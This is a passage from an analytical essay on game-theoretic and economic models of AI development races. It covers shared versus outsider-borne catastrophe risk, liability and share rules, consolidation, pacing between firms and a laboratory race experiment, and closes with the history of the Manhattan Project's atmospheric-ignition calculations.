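A disaster that harms only the winner has the opposite effect and lowers the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models this with a game in which two companies choose each round between a safe step and a faster unsafe one. At the end, a setback can wipe out the winner's earnings but not the loser's. In the 2013 model, if the losing team kept a fifth of the prize after a disaster and the winner kept nothing, the risk with two teams would fall from 50 to about 42 percent.

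### Remedies that depend on a shared disaster

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams to lower enmity. This works well if a disaster would leave everyone with nothing. In that case, with five teams and μ at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.3 cuts the risk from 80 to 33 percent. But if the winner would keep a fifth of the prize after a disaster, the risk is 100 percent at either level of enmity. At the lower level, the teams don't much mind each other's success, but each still wants to avoid being left with nothing.

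A windfall clause is a promise, made before anyone has won the race, to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the 2013 model and find that it makes firms safer, because losing is less bad for a firm when some of the winner's money goes to causes the firm also values.

Suppose two teams pledge half the prize to causes they value half as much as their own profits. With μ and e at 1, the formula for the clause lowers effective enmity to two-thirds, and the risk falls from 50 to 25 percent. If the winner also keeps a fifth of the prize after a disaster, and this is too small to count as a windfall, the risk is 75 percent with or without the clause. With these numbers, two effects of the pledge cancel. It makes losing less painful, but it also makes success less valuable to the winner without reducing what the winner would keep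 after a disaster.

Even the number of rivals can matter in a different way. In Polborn's model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology, and looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning but make a catastrophe more likely. A second competitor creates the danger, and further competitors reduce it, because each player is then less likely to win by loosening its restrictions slightly. The temptation to do so is proportional to

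[(N − 1)/N²] · π/(1 + π/N)

where N is the number of players and π is the value of winning compared with the harm that a catastrophe does to each player. If winning is worth a tenth of that harm, the expression is about 0.024 for two players and 0.016 for five.

The 1 in the second denominator is the harm to each player. If the players lose nothing in a catastrophe except the prize, that 1 becomes 0 and the expression reduces to (N − 1)/N, which is 0.5 for two players and 0.8 for five. The temptation is then far stronger, and it grows with the number of rivals. Polborn's conclusion that two rivals can be the worst case therefore applies when the catastrophe would harm the players, and it may not hold for disasters that harm outsiders instead.

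### One team and a direct gain from cutting safety

A team without rivals cuts safety only if it gains something directly by doing so. In the earlier example of a lone team, dropping all safety saved a tenth of the prize. Let the gain now be c for each unit of safety the team gives up, perhaps because it spends less on testing or can sell its product earlier. (The letter c stood for capability in the original model, but a lone team has nobody to outscore.) Its expected payoff is

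s + (1 − s)k + c(1 − s)

One more unit of safety brings the team an average gain of 1 − k and a loss of c. The team stays fully safe if c is below 1 − k and drops all safety if c is above it. When c is 0.3, the team drops all safety once k exceeds 0.7.

The table gives the risk of disaster when μ and e are both 1. By dropping all safety, the lone team gains 0.3, while the racing teams gain only a better chance of winning.

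| Fraction of the prize kept after a disaster (k) | One team | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 61% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Merging two teams into one helps most when a disaster would take away roughly half or two-thirds of the prize. Two racing teams would then take no precautions, while a single team would take every precaution. But if the developer would still keep 80 percent of the prize after a disaster, merging doesn't help.

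The comparison makes the racing teams look safer than they would be if the winner of a two-team race could also collect the gain of 0.3. That gain would have the same effect as adding 0.3 to k, and the risk would be 93 percent even for a disaster that destroyed the whole prize.

Caution jumps from perfect to none because each unit of safety requires the same sacrifice and prevents the same loss. If the last precautions require a greater sacrifice than the first, a lone developer chooses partial caution, even when a disaster would destroy the developer.

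In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop. Every advance carries some risk of ending both firms' profits forever. A firm counts as a monopolist if its rival never leaves the starting point. A monopolist continues as long as the percentage growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. For example, it continues if profits would grow by 3 percent over the next month and the chance of disaster that month is 2 percent. It stops when the two rates are equal.

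In the race model, competing firms provably never stop before a monopolist would, so the monopolist's stopping point is a minimum for the whole industry. Competition can take the technology further, but how much further varies a good deal. In one example, firms use the technology to lower their production costs and the hazard rate is constant. The total risk is about 23 percent with a monopolist and at most 25 percent with competing firms, so ending the competition would remove very little of the danger.

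The monopolist accepts a 23 percent risk even though a disaster would leave it with nothing. If it could keep half its profits afterwards, only half the hazard would count in its decision. On the same numbers, it would then continue until the total risk was about 42 percent. These figures come from a textbook market, not from data about AI, and a monopolist whose profits grew more slowly would stop sooner.

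### The share rule

The race model has no planner who counts outsiders' losses. A simple rule adds one and lets a developer choose how far to go, instead of only whether to be safe.

Let x be the amount of risk a developer takes, for instance by deploying systems it has not fully tested. Suppose the total benefit to the world is 2S√x, where S measures how valuable the technology is. The square root means that each additional unit of risk brings less benefit than the one before. Each unit of x also adds h to the probability of a disaster that costs the world L, so the expected loss is hLx.

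A developer with gain share γ and loss share λ chooses x to maximize

γ · 2S√x − λ · hLx

A little more risk brings it γS/√x per unit and costs it λhL. Setting these equal gives

x = (γ/λ)² · (S/hL)²

The planner counts the whole gain and the whole loss, so both shares equal 1 and the planner's choice is (S/hL)². The developer therefore takes (γ/λ)² times as much risk as the planner would. If the developer's shares of the gain and the loss are equal, however small, it makes the planner's choice. If it gets 10 percent of the gain and bears 1 percent of the loss, it takes 100 times the planner's risk, unless that would put x above its maximum.

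For a project with S at $5 trillion and L at $100 trillion, let h be 1, so that x is the probability of disaster and cannot exceed 100 percent.

| Gain share | Loss share | Chance of disaster the developer accepts | World's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.06% | +$0.19 trillion |
| 10% | 10% | 0.25% | +$0.25 trillion |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | $0 |
| 10% | 2% | 6.25% | −$3.75 trillion |
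| 10% | 1% | 25% | −$20 trillion |
| 10% | 0.5% | 100% | −$90 trillion |

Under this rule, the world would be better off without the project once the developer's gain share is more than twice its loss share. In the first row, the developer is more cautious than the planner would like, so the world misses some of the benefit.

The private risk threshold for a yes-or-no choice depended on γ/λ, but here the ratio is squared. A developer that can choose its level of risk keeps adding risk past the point where the planner would stop. Because each increase brings less benefit than the last, the developer has to add much more risk before its private gain falls to match its private loss.

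The exact multiple depends on the assumption that benefits grow with the square root of x. If returns diminished faster, with benefits proportional to the fourth root of x, shares of 10 and 1 percent would give about 22 times the planner's risk. If returns diminished more slowly, with benefits proportional to x to the power of three-quarters, the multiple would be 10,000. Equal shares would still give the planner's choice in both cases.

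The equal-shares condition that Choi and colleagues found for a monopolist has the same consequence for liability law. A firm that keeps a tenth of the benefit should be liable for a tenth of the harm, and full liability would make it too cautious.

The rule compares a developer with the planner for one kind of disaster at a time. Both would accept more risk of a smaller disaster, so size alone does not make the multiple larger for a regional disaster than for extinction. The multiple is larger for the regional disaster if the developer bears a smaller share of that loss than of the loss from extinction. This is probably true of a company whose leaders would die in an extinction but which would lose only some sales after a disaster abroad.

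The rule leaves out rivals, so it describes the risk that remains after competition ends. To see how much competition adds, we need a model that includes both sources of risk.

### How much of the danger comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates several reasons why AI companies might move too fast. Its model follows three laboratories through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

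Each laboratory divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research, and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent. A laboratory that puts more into capabilities finishes the race sooner, but has less time to learn how to make its systems safe. A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys what all of them own.

Gan measures a laboratory's impatience by its hurdle, which is the reduction in danger that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. Three things make up the hurdle:

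- **Discounting.** A laboratory prefers profits now to profits later, which contributes 0.25 percent a month.
- **The hazard externality.** When one laboratory speeds up, two-thirds of the expected loss falls on the other two, and it ignores that part. This adds 0.5 percent.
- **The contest.** The market rewards whoever gets ahead, so a month's head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. This adds 7.5 percent.

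Together they come to about 8.3 percent a month, so a racing laboratory would wait a month only if doing so reduced the danger by at least that much. If a lottery awarded the prize, speed would not affect who won, and the required reduction would be 0.75 percent. If a common rule set one research level for all three laboratories to maximize their joint payoff, the required reduction would be only 0.25 percent.

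| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's formula for the hurdle gives 0.25 percent when there is only one laboratory, the same as for the common rule. A sole developer would then take almost six years to do what racing laboratories do in 18 months, purely to protect its own stake. This result favors consolidation, but it depends on the developer being free to wait. If impatient investors or a foreign rival, for example, limited the delay to 12 months, even the best common rule would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

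All these percentages describe a scenario, not the real danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be if the other assumptions were right, but it cannot show that the contest is that strong.

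The share of the danger that comes from the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first had to count all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would close only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 percent.

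If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and the common rule lowers the chance to 3.8 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to explain the assumed speed in the model without a contest. So people who think AI is only moderately dangerous should expect less from ending the contest than the table suggests.

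### What a merger removes and what it leaves

Gan's hazard externality covers only the harm that one laboratory does to the others' stakes. The model leaves out losses to anyone else and benefits to customers. The 6 percent is therefore what the laboratories would choose together in their own interest. A planner who also counted everyone else's lives might want much less risk, although counting customers' benefits would favor more.

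A merger removes the contest, since no one is left to overtake. It also removes Gan's hazard externality, because a single owner bears the losses of all the laboratories it has bought. In Gan's model, that externality accounts for the entire difference between 75 and 6 percent.

A merger brings each firm's interests into line with the firms' joint interests, but it does not remove the owner's impatience or make the owner bear losses that fall on outsiders. Choi and colleagues separate the same two problems when they discuss policy. The law can set liability so that the firms' joint interests match society's, and then a second measure, such as reducing the advantage of launching first, must align each firm's interests with the joint ones.

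The losses that fall on outsiders can undo much of what the merger achieves. Gan assumes that a catastrophe destroys the developer's entire stake. If a sole developer would instead keep a fraction k of it, and P is the total chance of catastrophe that it runs, its hurdle becomes

0.25% × [1 + k/((1 − k)(1 − P))]

A developer that kept about 64 percent of its stake would have a hurdle of 0.75 percent and accept a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, the same chance that three separate laboratories would accept without a contest. A developer that kept about 87 percent would accept a chance of roughly 33 percent. These numbers use Gan's scenario with one payoff changed, as in the extension of the 2013 model, and are no better as forecasts than the original ones.

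Consolidation removes the extinction risk that comes from rushing to beat rivals, but it leaves whatever risk the remaining developer thinks is worth taking with its own life and money. Rivalry is only part of the problem when a catastrophe would spare the developer, which may have little more reason to be careful after the merger than before it.

Gan writes that the contest and the hazard externality would also disappear if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each one's research would speed up all of them equally. Gan admits that real publication is slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. Immediate publication would also leave outsiders' losses unchanged.

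A joint project can take some of those losses into account by admitting the people who would suffer them. Suppose a developer with 10 percent of the gain and 1 percent of the loss joins with countries that would get 20 percent of the gain and bear 30 percent of the loss. If the members decide by adding up their interests, the project has 30 percent of the gain and 31 percent of the loss, and under the share rule it takes slightly less risk than the planner would, instead of 100 times as much. The countries need a vote, because admitting them without one would leave the decision unchanged. If the new members were instead investors with 20 percent of the gain and only 1 percent of the loss, the project would take 225 times the planner's risk. Wider membership could help even if some rivals stayed outside. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can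 slow down or race, and assume that the firms would lose only their profits in a disaster. They note that if the firms also counted any of society's losses, it would be easier for both to hold back.

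## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains developers who have rivals

The safety gained from having a single developer depends partly on how careful competing developers would be. If fear of a disaster that ruined all of them already made them slow down, ending the competition would add little. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether such fear slows developers down, using similar-looking models with two developers, a reward for being ahead, and a catastrophe that neither can escape.

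### Why a shared loss can drop out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan imagines two countries that are both ready to deploy AGI. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Tan uses these quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it works.
- π is the probability that it works safely.
- D is what a catastrophe would cost each country.
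- I is the cost of deploying.
- S is the follower's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. A country that holds back saves the cost of deploying and gives up most of the prize, but it suffers just as much as the leader if the leader's AI goes wrong. When we subtract the follower's payoff from the leader's, D disappears, and leading is better than following whenever

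V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls this limit the preemption threshold and the disappearance of D the "cancellation effect".

A country could also compare deploying with a world in which nobody deploys, where its payoff is zero. Deploying is then worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This limit does depend on D. Tan calls the range between the two limits the "suicide region", where each country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

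Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of working safely, deploying it costs $1 trillion, a catastrophe would cost each country $10 trillion, and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is better than following if the prize exceeds $1.25 trillion, but it is better than nobody deploying only if the prize exceeds $3.75 trillion. With a prize of $3 trillion, the leader expects to lose $0.6 trillion and the follower $2 trillion. Each country goes ahead only because it expects the other to, as in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model.

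If the catastrophe would cost each country $100 trillion, the lower limit stays at $1.25 trillion and the upper one rises to $26.25 trillion, which makes the suicide region ten times as wide. The countries are no more willing to deploy than before, but many more of the prizes that would lead them to deploy are too small to justify the danger. Tan concludes that a small disaster would not slow the race merely by showing how bad a large one could be.

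A larger shared loss can make a country deploy sooner if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, deploying first seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With D at $10 trillion, that reduction is worth $1 trillion, which covers the cost of deploying, so the country would go first however small the prize. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". A country that thought its rival's AI was safer would likewise have a reason to let the rival go first, but developers seldom think that.

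### A loss that only the culprit bears

A penalty that falls only on the country that deployed reduces the leader's payoff but not the follower's, so it does not cancel out. Tan compares this with nuclear deterrence. A country that launches a first strike risks retaliation, while one that holds back can expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to strike.

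Suppose that a regulator makes the leader liable for an amount K if its AI proves unsafe. With S at zero, the leader now deploys only if

V > (I + (1 − π)K) / π

Tan's planner counts both countries' losses, which come to 2D, and deploys only if

V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

The two limits are equal when the liability K is 2D. In the example where D is $10 trillion, a liability of $20 trillion would raise the racing countries' limit from $1.25 trillion to the planner's $6.25 trillion.

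The leader is charged for its own loss as well as its rival's, even though it already bears its own, because it would bear the same loss if its rival deployed. Its own loss therefore gives it no reason to wait. A liability of D would make racing countries only as careful as a country without a rival, which would deploy above $3.75 trillion.

No country could post $20 trillion, and Tan accepts that the rule is impractical at that size. A smaller liability would still raise the limit somewhat. Nobody would be left to collect after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. Under the formula, however, the leader pays only when its AI is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a $4 trillion deposit would have the same effect in the example, because the expected loss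 would equal that of a 20 percent chance of losing $20 trillion.

Sharing the prize is another remedy. If the follower were sure of 40 percent of it, the countries would also wait until the prize reached $6.25 trillion.

Because shared losses cancel out, developers who take a race for granted might be more careful about a disaster that could bankrupt them than about one that would kill everyone. A survivable disaster for which the culprit alone paid $1 trillion would raise the racing countries' limit from $1.25 trillion to $1.5 trillion, but a catastrophe that cost both of them $100 trillion would not raise it at all.

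### What the rival would have done anyway

D cancels out because Tan assumes that if a country holds back, its rival deploys immediately, with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival might hold back too, waiting could prevent the disaster, so D would affect the country's decision.

Let m be the chance that the rival deploys if the first country waits. When nobody deploys, both countries get zero, so with S at zero the first country deploys only if

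V > (I + (1 − m)(1 − π)D) / π

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Smallest prize worth deploying for, if D is $10 trillion | Smallest prize worth deploying for, if D is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.25 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| 90% | $1.5 trillion | $3.75 trillion |
| 50% | $2.5 trillion | $13.75 trillion |
| 0% | $3.75 trillion | $26.25 trillion |

Tan's result is in the top row, and a country without a rival is in the bottom row. If the shared loss is large enough, even a 10 percent chance that the rival would hold back makes a considerable difference.

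In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyze the case where neither country has committed itself. Each must choose between normal and accelerated development without knowing what the other will choose. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

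Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Shared cost | Neither accelerates | Only this country accelerates | Only the other accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint would not hold unless someone enforced it. When the shared cost is 30, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each does best to develop normally if it expects the other to do the same. The game changes from the first kind to the second when the shared cost, c, exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here.

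If the other country is already accelerating, joining it is worth an extra 20 in both rows, so the shared cost doesn't affect the choice. The same is true in Tan's model. Tan says that the RAND report describes the choice before a race begins, while his own model describes a race already under way. The two results are compatible because a shared loss can stop a country from starting a race but not from joining one.

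The shared loss, c, includes only what the two countries lose themselves. If two-thirds of a loss of 30 fell on other countries, c would be 10 and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Abraham and colleagues leave out the possibility that one country can push the risk onto others more easily than its rival can, but they note that this ability would change that country's strategy.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, presents a model in which mutual restraint becomes stable at the same level of risk that would lead a self-interested developer with no rivals to refrain. This is because a developer whose rivals are refraining also chooses between building AI and nobody building it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, two sides that trusted each other could both refrain once the chance of doom was above 10 percent.

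The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom. In the comments, its author agrees that if the loser's AI were dangerous too, refraining could be best even when a rival builds. Suppose each AI has the same independent chance of causing doom, and doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good. If that chance is above about 11 percent, adding a second dangerous AI is worse than letting the rival win.

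Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, racing for it would risk both war between great powers and loss of control. States that cared about survival should therefore, in their view, prefer to cooperate. They may be right, but a trust dilemma can still end in a race if the states don't trust each other.

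Company leaders' statements fit either game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. People in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer everyone pausing to no one pausing. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether Hassabis and Amodei would keep to a pause when they could gain by secretly breaking it.

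### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

A race already under way does not have to continue at full speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like, under these rules:

- Each firm sees how advanced its rival is and chooses any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, which is racing.
- Safety advances by itself at speed g, which is slower than racing.
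- Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen, and it would end both firms' profits permanently.
- A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own technology improves and falls at the smaller rate β as its rival's improves.

They focus on two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level advance only as fast as safety does, and a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait for it. Firms that start much too far ahead of safety race even in the pacing pattern, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

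Suppose that α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm. A firm that slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its 20 percent growth, which is 10 percent a year, or (1 − g)α. If the rival slows too, it takes less of the firm's business, so the firm gives up only 5 percent a year, or (1 − g)(α − β).

These two numbers determine which patterns can last. The table assumes that the chance of disaster does not depend on how far ahead of safety the leader is.

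| Yearly chance of disaster when ahead of safety | Can racing last? | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Yes | No |
| 5% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% | No | Yes |

Between 5 and 10 percent, both firms would prefer pacing to racing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to keep the race going.

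Above 10 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The rival needs time to catch up, and until it does, neither firm's technology has outpaced safety. In Tan's model, countries have no such interval, because the follower is ready to deploy as soon as the leader hesitates. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms keep earning. The models' results differ mainly because of these assumptions about how close the rival is and how much a developer loses by being second. In both models, the disaster would harm the developers equally.

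The prospect of a shared disaster can even make it safer for a firm to pause. Pausing leaves its rival in front, but the rival would also lose all its profits in a disaster, so it has its own reason to be careful. The paused firm benefits from that caution.

This helps outsiders only if the firms would suffer with them. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 12 percent, but only a third of the possible disasters would end the firms' profits. The firms then respond to a 4 percent risk, and pacing breaks down. If no disaster would end their profits, they would race however great the danger to everyone else.

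### Secrecy and distrust

A firm that slows down in return for its rival's restraint has to know whether the rival is slowing down too. Firms can hide how advanced their unreleased models are, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay before each firm sees what the other has built. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead that lasts after its rival finds out.

Pacing can survive a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the growth rates above and profits discounted at 30 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the longest delay at about ten and a half months if the yearly chance of disaster is 6 percent, and about six years if it is 9 percent. Above 10 percent, pacing can survive any delay. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

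Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, is less encouraging, partly because it assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, since each knows that its own stop will persuade the other to stop too. But if each learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, both may continue until disaster is certain. The same thing happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Shortening the delay can also do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

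### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis used 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got half each.

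A player who had chosen Unsafe and won or tied for first place could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

The table shows how often people chose Unsafe after the first round, alongside the average points earned by two players who always made the same choice.

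| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

When the risk was 60 or 90 percent, pairs could have earned far more by both playing safe, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often in a 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing earlier results.

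People responded more clearly to their opponents' choices. In one analysis, the odds that someone would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment is better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that falling behind makes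 them reckless.

The game does not test shared death, because losing could protect a player from the catastrophe, and in an extinction it would protect nobody. Against an opponent who always chose Unsafe at the 90 percent level, a player who chose Safe once and Unsafe from then on would lose by half a step and keep about 17 points on average. Matching the opponent exactly would bring only 7.

The experiment also had no outsiders, and everyone had a rival, so its results don't show whether people would take more risk if a stranger bore the setback, or how careful they would be alone. Researchers could test Tan's cancellation effect by making one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. If Tan is right, the size of a shared setback should matter little to people who are sure their opponent will choose Unsafe.

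### Taking the rival away

In Tan's model, a developer that loses its rival starts comparing deployment with a world where nobody deploys, so its own share of a catastrophe again affects its decision. How much this helps depends on who would bear the loss. The table keeps the earlier example and assumes in every row that a disaster costs the world $20 trillion. When the race ends, the former rival stops developing AI but can still suffer from a disaster.

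| Who bears the loss | Smallest prize worth deploying for, with a rival | Without a rival | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two developers, half each | $1.25 trillion | $3.75 trillion | $6.25 trillion |
| The culprit pays $1 trillion and outsiders bear the rest | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $6.25 trillion |
| Outsiders bear all of it | $1.25 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $6.25 trillion |

Removing a developer's rival makes the developer much more careful about a disaster that would hit both of them, but no more careful about disasters that fall on outsiders.

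In the top row, a sole developer would also need less liability to match the planner. It already counts its own $10 trillion, so the law would have to add only the other $10 trillion, which is half of what Tan's rule requires for a race.

While it lasts, a large lead can have the same effect as having no rival. Tan expects that a leader would stop racing and weigh the danger properly if it had reliable proof that its rival could not deploy for years. The pressure to race would return as the rival caught up, and a country about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

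Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, a firm with no rival can be less willing to slow down than two firms that watch each other. With the same growth rates, a lone firm that paces, keeping to the speed of safety, gives up 10 percentage points of growth a year and gains nothing from a rival's restraint. It would therefore pace only if the yearly chance of disaster was above 10 percent, whereas the two firms could pace at anything above 5 percent. If the chance was 6 percent and profits were discounted at 30 percent, racing would be worth 6.25 times the lone firm's current yearly profit and pacing only 5 times. Two rivals might hold each other back at that risk, since each would know that speeding up would restart the race.

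This contrasts with *Racing to Ruin*, where competing firms never stop before a monopolist would. Rivals can be more careful than a sole developer only if they can respond to a broken promise by speeding up again. The comparison also assumes that better technology would raise a monopolist's profit as fast as it raises the profit of a firm that can take customers from a rival. If the monopolist's profit grew by only 10 percent a year because it already had most of the customers, it too would pace at any risk above 5 percent.

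## What past projects did about shared and unshared dangers

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, faced both shared and unshared dangers within three years. Its scientists feared for a time that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, themselves included. They also learned that radioactive dust from a test could harm ranching families in New Mexico, who had no say and did not know the bomb existed.

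By the time of the test, the project was close to being a sole developer. Its scientists had started work because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had mostly given up on building one by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and it surrendered in May 1945. The Soviet Union was years behind. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) explains that the hurry that July came from the war with Japan and from diplomacy. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered the test for July 16 so that Truman would know whether he had a working bomb.

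### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group in Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nuclei until the reaction spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater might fuse the same way. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group and later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

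Hans Bethe, who became head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did an early check. In a 1991 interview, reproduced in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller then had Emil Konopinski study the question in more detail.

The best-known version of that work is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough. The loss is so large because electrons in the hot air give off x-rays,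 which pass through the air and escape (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the safety factor. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, but no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius, which would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

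LA-602 still ends with a call for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not rule out ignition entirely before the test. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure it, without telling the young scientists who used it what the measurements were for. Fusion turned out to be even less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

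Bethe said it was "absolutely clear" before Trinity that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and he was right about the physics. But he relied on theory that nobody outside the project had reviewed, and the measurements came years later.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton. As Inside Science quotes it, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower.

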